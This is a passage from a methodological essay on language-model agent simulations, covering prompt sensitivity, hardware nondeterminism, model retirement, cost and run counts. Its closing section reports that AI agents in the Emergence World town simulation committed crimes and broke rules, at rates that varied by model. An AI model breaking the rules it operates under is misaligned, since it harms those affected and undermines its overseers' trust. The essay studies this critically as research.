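The format of the agents' memory mattered much less. Ye and colleagues gave agents the history of earlier rounds either as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, and most differences in cooperation were below 10 points. In the October results, only GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant effect, of 6.2 points at most. This is reassuring, since every modeller has to choose some format for memory. But Ye and colleagues always wrote the persona as a paragraph, and GPT-5.2 agents given that format hardly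 ever defected in the persona test. A history of steady cooperation reads much the same in any format, so memory format might matter more in a game where agents' choices vary more.

Changing the game's description had intermediate effects. The largest for GPT-5.2 was 19.3 points, between a standard description and a moralised one. If the moralised version added 19.3 points, cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7%, yet the same paragraph persona had produced 98.2% in the persona test. The most likely reason for this gap, which the researchers did not set out to test, is that the prompts differed elsewhere. The model is asked for "a reasonable action" in the general template, but is told to maximise total points in the standard description.

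### Are the three personas equivalent?

The paragraph describes a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" who looks for patterns to exploit and adjusts its strategy "while staying competitive". The list turns this into four commands: maximise your long-term payoff, study the opponent for exploitable patterns, adjust strategy to gain advantage, and stay strategic and competitive. Competitiveness, an aside in the paragraph, now ranks equally with payoff. Beating an opponent is a different aim from earning the most points, and someone who gave the two equal weight could reasonably defect more often.

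The table contains the same four phrases as the list, word for word, but the cooperation rate was 74 points higher with the table for GPT-5.2 agents and 63 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The wording of the commands therefore cannot explain the gap on its own.

The table adds a label to each phrase. The payoff is the "Goal" and competitiveness is only the "Style", which restores some of the ranking that was lost in the list. One could still argue that the models responded to this difference in meaning, but that would not explain why Gemini cooperated equally little with both formats. Testing a list with the same labels would help show whether the labels or the format made the difference.

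The personas are not perfectly equivalent, but they are close enough that most researchers would have treated the choice between them as a matter of taste. A human player would probably not swing from 98% to 23% because of it. The experiment is better evidence that seemingly trivial choices can decide an outcome than that formatting alone can.

The three game descriptions differ more plainly, and a model that responds to their wording is responding to different information. The moralised one adds a judgement by describing defection as exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A third version wrongly calls cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier", because a cooperator can end up with nothing while a defector always gets at least 1 point.

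Wording also changes unintentionally. The appendix to the May paper prints the paragraph persona twice, but "long-term" describes the payoff in one version, while "in the long term" describes staying competitive in the other.

### A social network with fixed opinions

Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social-media users discussing AI regulation for 15 rounds. Each agent kept a fixed opinion and could post, repost, reply or stay silent after seeing its neighbours' recent posts. They measured how much the agents interacted with others of the same opinion, from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (contact only within their own group).

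One of the design changes added links between like-minded agents to the starting network, and GPT-5.2's final score rose from 0.142 to 0.287. This result is sensible, and it indicates under what conditions a claim about echo chambers would hold.

In October, Ye and colleagues changed only the format of the agents' profiles, from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.194, a bigger shift than the different networks had produced. The agents almost always chose the same type of action as before, but they directed 5 percentage points more of their reposts and replies at people who disagreed with them. Gemini's score fell by 0.035, and the other two models' scores did not change significantly.

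Some design results differed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the extra posts made a difference of only 0.001, while the higher activity raised the score by 0.068. The papers used different statistical tests, which cannot explain the change in the effect of extra posts because the choice of test does not alter an average difference. Either the set-up changed or 30 runs were too few to estimate the effects reliably.

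### Comparing a language model with a known rule

An earlier method starts from a rule-based model whose correct behaviour is known. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used a rule for changing opinions that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002. Each agent's opinion is a number *x* between −1 and 1. In every round, the agent listens only to neighbours whose opinions are within a distance ε of its own, and takes their average:

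*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = the average of *x*ⱼ(*t*) over all neighbours *j* with |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ ε.

If ε is 0.5, an agent at 0.2 with neighbours at 0.1, 0.4 and −0.8 ignores the last one, which is more than ε away, and moves to 0.25, the average of the other two. Depending on ε, a population can reach a consensus or split into groups that ignore each other.

Ju and colleagues ran the same step with a language model in three operations. First, the program encodes each number as a phrase, such as "moderately in favor of" a free market, and the model writes a tweet expressing that view. Second, ordinary code selects the neighbours within ε, and the model reads their tweets and generates a new opinion. Third, the model decodes the new opinion into a number from −5 to 5 in response to further prompts.

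If *f* is one step of the rule and *h* is one pass through the chain, the inconsistency *C* is the average error over all *T* steps:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ E[*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *h*(*x*ₜ))].

Here *L* is either the distance between the two new opinions or simply 1 when their signs differ and 0 when they agree. The sensitivity to a change of prompt is then

*S* = |*C*(prompt) − *C*(varied prompt)|.

A large *S* shows sensitivity to the prompt, but a small *S* does not rule it out. For example, if one prompt shifts every opinion one point towards the free market and another shifts every opinion one point towards a planned economy, both have an average distance error of 1, so *S* is zero.

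Ju and colleagues compared the percentage of new opinions with the wrong sign under their original prompts and two variants, in a population of 20 Llama-2 agents.

| Chance that two agents are linked | Original | Reworded question | Single question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.7 (7.0) | 26.3 (19.4) | 58.0 (26.5) |
| 0.5 | 15.5 (9.1) | 18.4 (16.3) | 55.8 (31.7) |
| 0.9 | 9.2 (2.7) | 23.2 (18.8) | 48.4 (30.3) |
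| 1.0 | 11.8 (9.2) | 44.0 (22.9) | 49.3 (33.0) |

The paper highlights the last row, in which errors rise from 11.8% to 44.0% and 49.3%. Rewording the question raises errors by 32 points in that row, compared with 11, 3 and 14 points in the others, and the spreads are wide enough that the 3-point increase means very little. Ju and colleagues call the result worse than a random agent, but in their own baseline a random agent gets 65.7% of signs wrong in the same setting.

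The single-question variant did badly in every row, but it is hardly the same prompt, because it changes how the program elicits the answer. The original asks whether a text's author supports a position and then how strongly. The variant replaces both questions with one choice from eleven options, running from strong opposition to strong support.

Both variants change only the decoding prompts and keep the agents' personas, reading material and instructions for forming an opinion the same. The experiment therefore shows that turning text into numbers is sensitive to the prompt, but much less about how the agents behave. Ju and colleagues had also searched by hand for prompts that matched the rule, and a prompt chosen for its good fit will usually fit better than variants that nobody tuned.

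The error measure adds to the problem because it counts "a bit in favor" as a wrong sign when the rule's answer rounds to neutral, and the model was least reliable near neutral. With the original prompts, excluding the agents' neutral answers cuts the error in the last row from 11.8% to 1.7%.

A cleaner test of format removed line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts. In one setting, Llama-3's average distance from the rule fell from 2.1 to 1.2. In the other 23 comparisons, across two models and twelve settings, the distance changed by 0.4 or less. The method is good because the rule provides a correct answer to compare against, which most simulations lack, but these results support a weaker conclusion than the headline row suggests.

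### How interaction changes the size of a shift

Ju and colleagues feed the opinions computed by the rule back into the model at every step, so errors cannot build up as they can in an ordinary simulation. Random errors tend to cancel when agents average each other's opinions, but an error caused by the prompt is usually the same for every agent, so averaging does not remove it. If the wording adds 0.05 to every agent's opinion in each round, a group that starts near the middle of a 2-unit scale will drift by 0.75 over fifteen rounds.

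Interaction between agents can also amplify the effect of prompt wording. Suppose a player cooperates except for an occasional slip, and defects for good once the other player has defected. The player slips in 1% of rounds with one wording and 10% with another. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player cooperates in 99% of rounds with the first wording and 90% with the second, a gap of 9 points. When two such players meet for ten rounds, a single slip by either soon ends cooperation for both. Average cooperation is then about 91% with the first wording and 45% with the second, a gap of 46 points.

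Ye and colleagues tested for this effect by having each model play against a copy of itself and against four written rules: copy the opponent's last move, choose at random, always cooperate, and always defect. For GPT-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against the rules and 75 against a copy. The change was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5 (78 points, compared with 32 against the rules) and Gemini (36, compared with 7), but smaller for DeepSeek (1, compared with 10).

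The table produced the opposite pattern in GPT-5.2, with a change of 59 points against fixed rules and 1 point against a copy. In the May results, Ye and colleagues found that agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph when the opponent always cooperated. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest possible difference, and the table agents must have defected in every round while the paragraph agents always cooperated. Yet two table agents facing each other cooperated about 97% of the time. A researcher who tested the agents only against fixed rules would have singled out the table as the risky format and underestimated the effect of the list.

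In the October study's 48 comparisons across models and pairs of wordings, interaction enlarged the difference in 9, reduced it in 15 and had no clear effect in 24. The term "butterfly effect", which suggests that small differences grow, therefore does not describe the usual result.

The comparison is also flawed because the prompt describes the opponent differently in the two kinds of game. It describes a fixed policy in games against a rule, but "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing" in games between copies. A strategic player has good reason to treat a copy of itself differently from a fixed policy, so the measured effect of interaction includes the effect of that extra information. Giving the model the same description of its opponent in both kinds of game would separate the two effects.

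### Auditing a claim

Rule-based simulations are also sensitive to their parameters and starting conditions, and studies of people are sensitive to sampling and question wording. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that other fields have developed routines for handling sensitivity. For example, social scientists rerun an analysis under many defensible choices and report how often the conclusion holds. That answer seems right. Sensitivity alone does not disqualify a method, but its presence in other methods does not justify a study that tried only one prompt.

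Their proposed routine has two parts. The first, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), lists things to vary. It has eight design-level dimensions, including the model, the agents' memory, interaction rules and population size. Its five representation-level dimensions are format, the order and authority of instructions, wording, the presentation of past events, and the sequence of interactions.

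The second part, the Social Simulation Audit Card, applies the list to a particular claim. For the two-lab simulation, the claim might be that the lagging lab's safety spending dips and then recovers. The researchers would choose the changes to test and classify each as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. The size of the starting gap would be relevant, and the format of the persona would not. Before looking at any results, they would also decide what counts as survival, for instance a dip of at least 0.05 and a return to 0.28 within twenty rounds in nine runs out of ten. After the runs, they would report the size of each effect and give the claim one of four verdicts:

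- *robust*, if it survives every change tested, with enough coverage and precision
- *scope-limited*, if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions
- *implementation-sensitive*, if an irrelevant choice substantially changes it
- *inconclusive*, if the tests are too few or too imprecise.

Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own GPT-5.2 results. They classified the claim that agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive. They classified the claim that the social network forms echo chambers as inconclusive, because they had not decided in advance how much clustering would count as an echo chamber. Setting that threshold beforehand may be the most useful habit the card encourages.

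Each extra wording multiplies the number of runs, so no study can test everything. The May paper advises researchers to focus on the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, try several alternatives for each, and use several models before generalising. The first recommendation is the least secure, because the same paper argues that nobody can tell which choices matter without testing them. Few people would have guessed, for example, that bullet points mattered more than a moralised description of the game.

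A finding that a simulation is robust applies only to the versions that someone tested, and it does not show that the simulation is realistic. Agents that behave like the same average persona under every wording would pass the audit but still misrepresent how people behave. Ye and colleagues also leave measurement out of the taxonomy, treating it as something that happens after the simulation. The decoding prompts in Ju and colleagues' experiment do not fit neatly into that division, because in a running simulation the decoded number determines what happens next.

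The audit is hardest to apply to simulations of AI companies and AI systems. Ye and colleagues designed it for simulations of human-like individuals and exclude those whose agents mainly represent states, other collective bodies or machines. The list of things to vary carries over fairly easily, but the method for judging which differences should matter does not. That method relies on human studies or established social theory, which offer little guidance on the board of an AI lab or a future AI system.

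## Runs that cannot be repeated

Suppose a modeller adds random bonuses to the rule-based version of the two-lab simulation and runs it 1,000 times. In run 637, the lagging lab's safety spending falls to zero and stays there for twenty rounds. The modeller reruns the simulation with that run's seed and gets the same collapse in the same round. The modeller can print every variable during the rerun, or remove one of the leader's bonuses and see whether the collapse still happens.

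With language-model agents, an odd run like this usually can't be repeated. Running the simulation again produces different sentences, different budgets and perhaps no collapse. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from the arithmetic on the server and from companies changing or withdrawing their models.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

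*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature. Suppose the lagging lab's model is about to write its budget signal for safety, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "less", with a score of 2, and "same", with a score of 1. The probability of "less" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means that the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

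At higher temperatures the program draws a token at random, using the same kind of generator that supplies the bonuses in a rule-based simulation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that such a draw is repeatable in principle, since the same text will result if the model, prompt, sampling method, generator state and numerical computation are all kept the same. Sampling by itself therefore does not prevent a run from being replayed, but someone using a model on a company's server controls only some of these conditions.

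One different token can matter much more in an agent than in a chatbot. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same complaint several times. It might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. Each action gives the agent different information, so its later prompts differ too. If the lagging lab writes "same" instead of "less" in the first month, that changes the gap, the memo to its future self and everything its rival later reads about it.

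Hydari and Iqbal also list sources of variation outside the model, such as live web pages, timeouts and retries, which a seed cannot control. These affect simulations less because the simulated world is mostly code. But if a program sends out several agents' requests at once and posts the replies in order of arrival, network delays determine which agent speaks first. The modeller can prevent this by posting the replies in a fixed order.

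Setting the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable also changes the simulated population. Given identical prompts and the scores above, about 73 of 100 labs would cut safety at a temperature of 1, and all 100 would cut it at zero. This would further reduce the variation among agents that already vary too little.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

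Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. The resulting differences rarely matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, with the same question and preceding text, "have" won by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text.

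*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the computations that produce a token normally don't depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The order of the additions can still change between two identical requests, but the common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

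A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides the work. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The server would produce the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users cannot arrange that.

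Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero, and got 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while 8 said "New York City". That first difference is harmless, since Queens is part of New York City, but the answers kept diverging. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

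After the software was changed to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the number of stored digits affects whether a model's answers can be repeated. They ran four open models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps two or three decimal digits, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between set-ups. With the 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% did.

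The same model's accuracy on a 30-question competition had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9 percentage points (nearly three questions) in BF16 and zero in FP32. Two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Reasoning models write far more tokens, so small numerical errors have more chances to change a token, and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

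In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities themselves. Rounding noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. The pattern was similar across four models and several kinds of processor. Rounding therefore affects sampling at higher temperatures as well, and close decisions, such as whether a lab should cut safety this month, are the most exposed to it.

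### The odds of replaying a whole simulation

A small chance of divergence adds up over a simulation. Ye and colleagues' social network had 100 agents and 15 rounds. If every agent makes one call per round, a run of that size has 1,500 calls. Suppose each call has a probability of 0.001 of producing a different answer when someone repeats it. An exact replay succeeds only if none of them diverges, and the probability of that is

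0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

About 78% of replays would fail, and half of all replays would have diverged by call 693, in the seventh round. For a replay to have a 95% chance of success, the divergence rate would have to be about one in 29,000 calls.

The figure of 0.001 is an assumption, and it is too low for long answers. In the Feynman test, 0.8% of the answers had already diverged at the first point where any of them differed. Even the 2.2% divergence rate that Yuan and colleagues found with FP32 would make it practically impossible to replay 1,500 answers of that length on different hardware. The calculation also treats the calls as independent. A busy hour on the server would probably affect many calls together, so some replays would have several divergences and others none, and the success rate would be somewhat higher than calculated.

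A divergence doesn't always change the outcome. If a strategy team explains its budget in different words but still chooses "less", the budget is the same. But the new wording often ends up in another agent's prompt or in the team's own memory, and later calls then become requests that the original run never made. From that point the replay is a separate run, though it may still produce a similar result.

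### Models that change or disappear

Researchers who use a hosted model also depend on the company to keep it available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's version name. It plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Romanou and colleagues' tests of prompt changes, on January 22, 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed the largest effect of the bulleted persona in Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, is still available, but Anthropic committed to keeping it only until October 15, 2026. Ye and colleagues published their fuller results that month, so other researchers may not have long to check them on the same model.

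OpenAI's schedule is similar. On October 1, 2026, it gave notice that GPT-5.1 would shut down on April 1, 2027. Versions that customers have fine-tuned shut down at the same time as the base model, so a research group can lose a model it helped train.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company can later point an alias to a different model. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where one exists. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may also replace a model without announcing it. They note that OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help users notice changes, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

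Researchers can no longer set the temperature on the newest hosted models. Anthropic removed the setting and two related sampling controls from the October 21, 2026 version of its programming interface, and advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be turned off. The same rule removes access to token probabilities, which Fu and colleagues suggest using to estimate the effect of rounding from a single run. The common advice to "set the temperature to zero" therefore can't be followed on some of the most capable models, and asking for steadier behaviour in the prompt changes its wording, which can have side effects.

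Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts researchers off from ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models public again eventually. For now, researchers can apply for continued use of Claude Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes, but Anthropic has not committed to offering this for every model. An outside group that wants to check a published simulation may therefore need permission from the company whose model it is testing.

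McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, that proprietary models are a risk to psychological research. They want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report model use. The case is at least as strong for simulations, where one run can contain thousands of model calls.

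### What has to repeat

Besides an identical run or the same distribution of outcomes, researchers may want another model to lead to the same conclusion.

To confirm most scientific claims, a repeat study needs to produce the same distribution of outcomes. If a study reports that labs cut safety in 60% of runs, a second team should also get about 60%, given enough runs, but it doesn't need to reproduce run 637. Exact replay also doesn't make a weak finding stronger. A result that appears with only one random seed in a rule-based simulation is an accident, even though anybody can reproduce it exactly. Word-for-word replay is mainly useful for finding bugs and for working out why a particular run went the way it did.

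Rounding probably has little effect on the distribution of a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues also had their models sample at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 answers to each of the 30 competition questions, and compared average accuracy across six set-ups. For the reasoning model that varied so much at temperature zero, the standard deviation was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers per question, it was lower in BF16, at 0.4 points, than in FP32, at 0.7. Drawing 480 new answers can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points by chance alone, although Yuan and colleagues treat numerical precision as an important extra source of variance here. Their results are consistent with rounding acting like a new random draw, without shifting the average. Replacing or updating the model is a much bigger threat, because the new model has its own distribution.

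Whether a conclusion should hold for other models depends on what the agents represent. A claim about real AI labs should hold when another capable model plays the labs. If it doesn't, as with the bulleted persona that transformed GPT-5.2's behaviour but hardly affected DeepSeek's, the result reflects the model used and is weak evidence about labs. If the claim is instead that a particular AI system lies, testing another model doesn't test that claim, and nobody can repeat the study if the company withdraws the system.

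Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't try to remove the variation between runs. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and reducing this to one answer per prompt hides both the model's uncertainty and rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers are looking for. Suppose a simulated lab has a 3% chance each month of disbanding its safety team. Over 40 months, the chance that this happens at least once is 70%. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely answer, so the lab never disbands the team if the situation doesn't change.

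This is a good argument against temperature zero and relying on single runs, but a weaker one against repeatable computation. Seeds have always given rule-based modellers both variation between runs and the ability to repeat any run. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from rounding errors, and want variation to reflect the model's own uncertainty. If an answer changes because other customers are using the same model service heavily, a researcher learns nothing about the simulated lab from that change.

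### How far the remedies go

Open weights solve the problem of disappearing models, because a research group can keep a downloaded model unchanged indefinitely. The group can also set the temperature. But the arithmetic still varies between runs, and the models that Yuan and colleagues tested gave diverging answers even though all of them had open weights. An open model is also no substitute when the study is about a closed one.

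Deterministic serving deals with the batch problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running open models, built on Thinking Machines Lab's method. In their tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was 34%, so a set of simulations that normally takes ten hours would take about thirteen and a half. That seems acceptable, at least for the runs behind a study's main result.

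SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so it can repeat random draws at temperatures above zero. This nearly restores the repeatability of a seeded rule-based simulation. A modeller can compute each seed from the run, agent and round numbers, so that an extra retry by one agent doesn't change the other agents' draws. The first release didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it guaranteed identical results only when no more than two GPUs shared a model's calculations.

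Software that fixes the order of additions can still give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version, so a study has to report the GPU type and software version it used. Higher precision helps more when the hardware differs, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Customers of a hosted model can use these options only if the company offers them.

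Researchers can store transcripts whatever model they use. A complete record of prompts and answers lets other people check whether a striking quotation was typical, recode the agents' decisions, or find a mistake in the program that updated the simulated world. They can also replay the simulation by feeding the recorded answers to the program instead of calling the model.

Playback fails when someone changes anything that reaches a prompt. Suppose a critic has the leader match the lagging lab's safety cuts, as in the earlier test of the rule. The gap in the second round would then be 1 instead of 0.9. The transcript contains no answer to a message with a gap of 1, so the critic has to call the model again, which may no longer be available.

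Hosted reasoning models complicate this further, because part of each agent's history is reasoning that the company stores in a protected form. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request fails by default if a program edits an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it. If a different, unlinked account sends the stored conversation, the server drops the reasoning and the request succeeds. A second research team could therefore continue a published transcript with an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning, and the team might not notice unless it had switched on an optional report. Modellers can avoid this by sending each agent a self-contained prompt in every round, with the agent's memory written out as ordinary text.

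## Cost and the number of runs

When nobody can replay a run exactly, the evidence from a simulation is the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Each run with language-model agents costs money, and many studies have only a few runs.

### What a run costs

The cost of one run is

agents × rounds × calls per decision × tokens per call × price per token.

Companies charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, so the last two terms must be calculated separately for each. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At one call per agent per round, a run the size of Ye and colleagues' social network needs 100 × 15 = 1,500 calls. If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 in each call, a call costs 2.4 cents for input and 2 cents for output. The run costs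 $66, and thirty runs cost $1,980.

The token counts are assumptions, and real ones can be much higher. Using separate calls for an agent to reflect, forecast its rival's move and decide roughly triples the cost. Memory also raises the cost. If every round adds 500 tokens of history to each agent's prompt, doubling the run from 15 to 30 rounds nearly triples its cost, from $108 to $306.

A laptop can finish 1,000 runs of the rule-based two-lab model in about a second, using negligible electricity. Much bigger rule-based models are affordable too. *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses software that can simulate tens of millions of rule-based agents on consumer graphics cards.

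### Agents in the same run are not independent

Thirty runs with 100 agents each produce 3,000 agents but not 3,000 independent observations, because agents in the same run read each other's messages and react to the same events. Suppose that in one run a simulated lab announces a breakthrough in the second round, and most of the other labs cut safety spending in response. In another run, no lab makes such an announcement and few cut spending. The 100 agents in each run then provide little more information than one agent would.

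If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run, the effective sample size is

(runs × agents) / (1 + (agents − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation ρ between agents in the same run is 0.1, the 3,000 agents are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. They are equivalent to 59 if ρ is 0.5, and to 30, the number of runs, if ρ is 1. Researchers cannot estimate ρ from a single run, because the estimate depends on how much runs differ. The safe choice is to treat the run as the unit of analysis, as Ye and colleagues do.

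### What a few runs can rule out

Suppose a failure, such as a lab disbanding its safety team, occurs in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure never appears, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all without the failure | Upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
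| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

After ten clean runs, the failure could still occur in up to a quarter of all runs. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs, which would cost about $19,700 at $66 a run, and even 1% is not very reassuring for a catastrophic failure.

Showing that a failure can happen takes far fewer runs. If the failure appears in the only run, the same kind of calculation excludes rates below 5%.

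Comparing two conditions can take hundreds of runs. Suppose labs cut safety in 40% of runs under one regulation and 60% under another. A study needs about 95 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) with the usual two-sided 5% test. At $66 each, the 190 runs cost $12,540. If the rates are 45% and 55%, the study needs about 390 runs per condition.

With 30 runs per condition, a study would detect the 20-point difference only about a third of the time. With ten, the chance falls to about 15%, and the observed gap would have to reach roughly 44 points to be significant, so any study that detected the effect would report it at more than twice its real size. Thirty runs were plenty, however, to detect the 75-point gap between Ye and colleagues' paragraph and list personas.

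### More runs or more prompts

Extra runs reduce only one kind of error. Suppose the outcome is the share of rounds in which the lagging lab cuts safety. Its true average varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of σp, and runs of the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of σr. If a researcher tries *P* prompts with *R* runs each, the variance of the overall mean is

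σp²/*P* + σr²/(*PR*).

Running the same prompt more often reduces the error from variation between runs (σr) but not the error from variation between prompts (σp). With σp = 0.20, σr = 0.30 and a budget of 60 runs, using one prompt gives a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.0015), or about 0.20, and even a million runs would not bring it below 0.20. Using twelve prompts with five runs each gives √(0.0033 + 0.0015), or about 0.07, at the same cost as 60 runs of one prompt.

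The researcher with one prompt would not notice the problem, because the standard error calculated from the spread among the 60 runs would be about 0.04, a fifth of the real figure. Using sixty prompts with one run each would give a standard error of about 0.05, slightly better than twelve prompts with five runs each, but then nobody could tell how much of the variation came from the prompts and how much from chance.

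The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of the wordings a sensible researcher might use. Twelve paraphrases by the same person are probably more alike than that, so the true error will be larger than the formula gives. The average may also hide differences between wordings. For example, GPT-5.2's cooperation averaged about 61% across the paragraph and list personas but was not close to 61% with either. Wording affects comparisons between conditions less, provided the researcher uses the same prompts in each. A wording that raises safety cuts equally under both regulations doesn't change the comparison, and one that raises them unequally changes it only by the difference.

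### How many runs recent studies used

Some researchers have adopted 30 runs as a standard. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs, which give no measure of uncertainty. It simulated 30 days on a technology forum 30 times with different seeds and compared the results with 30 matching periods from a real site, Voat. It argues that chance interactions can make runs develop differently, so a study has to describe the variation between runs rather than average it away.

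Other studies use far fewer runs. In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based control ten times per task and each language model three times. The language models got fewer runs even though their behaviour was harder to predict, presumably because they cost more. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few language-model runs to conclude much about distributions, and use them mainly to read the agents' reasoning and check the direction of effects.

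*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), one of the year's most widely noticed simulations, reported a single run per condition. It put ten agents in a virtual town for 15 days, with jobs, a constitution, votes and more than 120 tools. Four worlds each used one model throughout (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth mixed all four. The Claude agents all survived and committed no crimes, while the Grok agents were all dead within four days. The Gemini agents all survived, but their crimes kept mounting. The GPT-5-mini agents all died, and three agents were left in the mixed world. Fortune (2026) presented the experiment as a way to see what kind of world each model builds.

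Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times" and found the same broad outcome, but their figures come from one representative run of each. The repeats make it likely that the largest differences, such as whether all the agents die, come from the models rather than chance. They are weaker evidence about rare events. If "several" meant three, and no Claude run contained a crime, the true share of such runs with a crime could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence).

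The finer comparisons are less reliable. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the agents around them, partly because Claude agents broke no rules among themselves but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed world, which amounts to three violations, all by the same agent. Grok agents' violation rate fell much more, from 4.6% of actions to 0.4%, but this comparison is between a Grok world that lasted four days and three agents in one mixed world. Agents with the same model could also differ greatly within a single world. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world broke rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions, and the first two committed 216 of the world's 237 violations. Akkil and colleagues describe their results as illustrations that do not support rankings or causal claims about the models.

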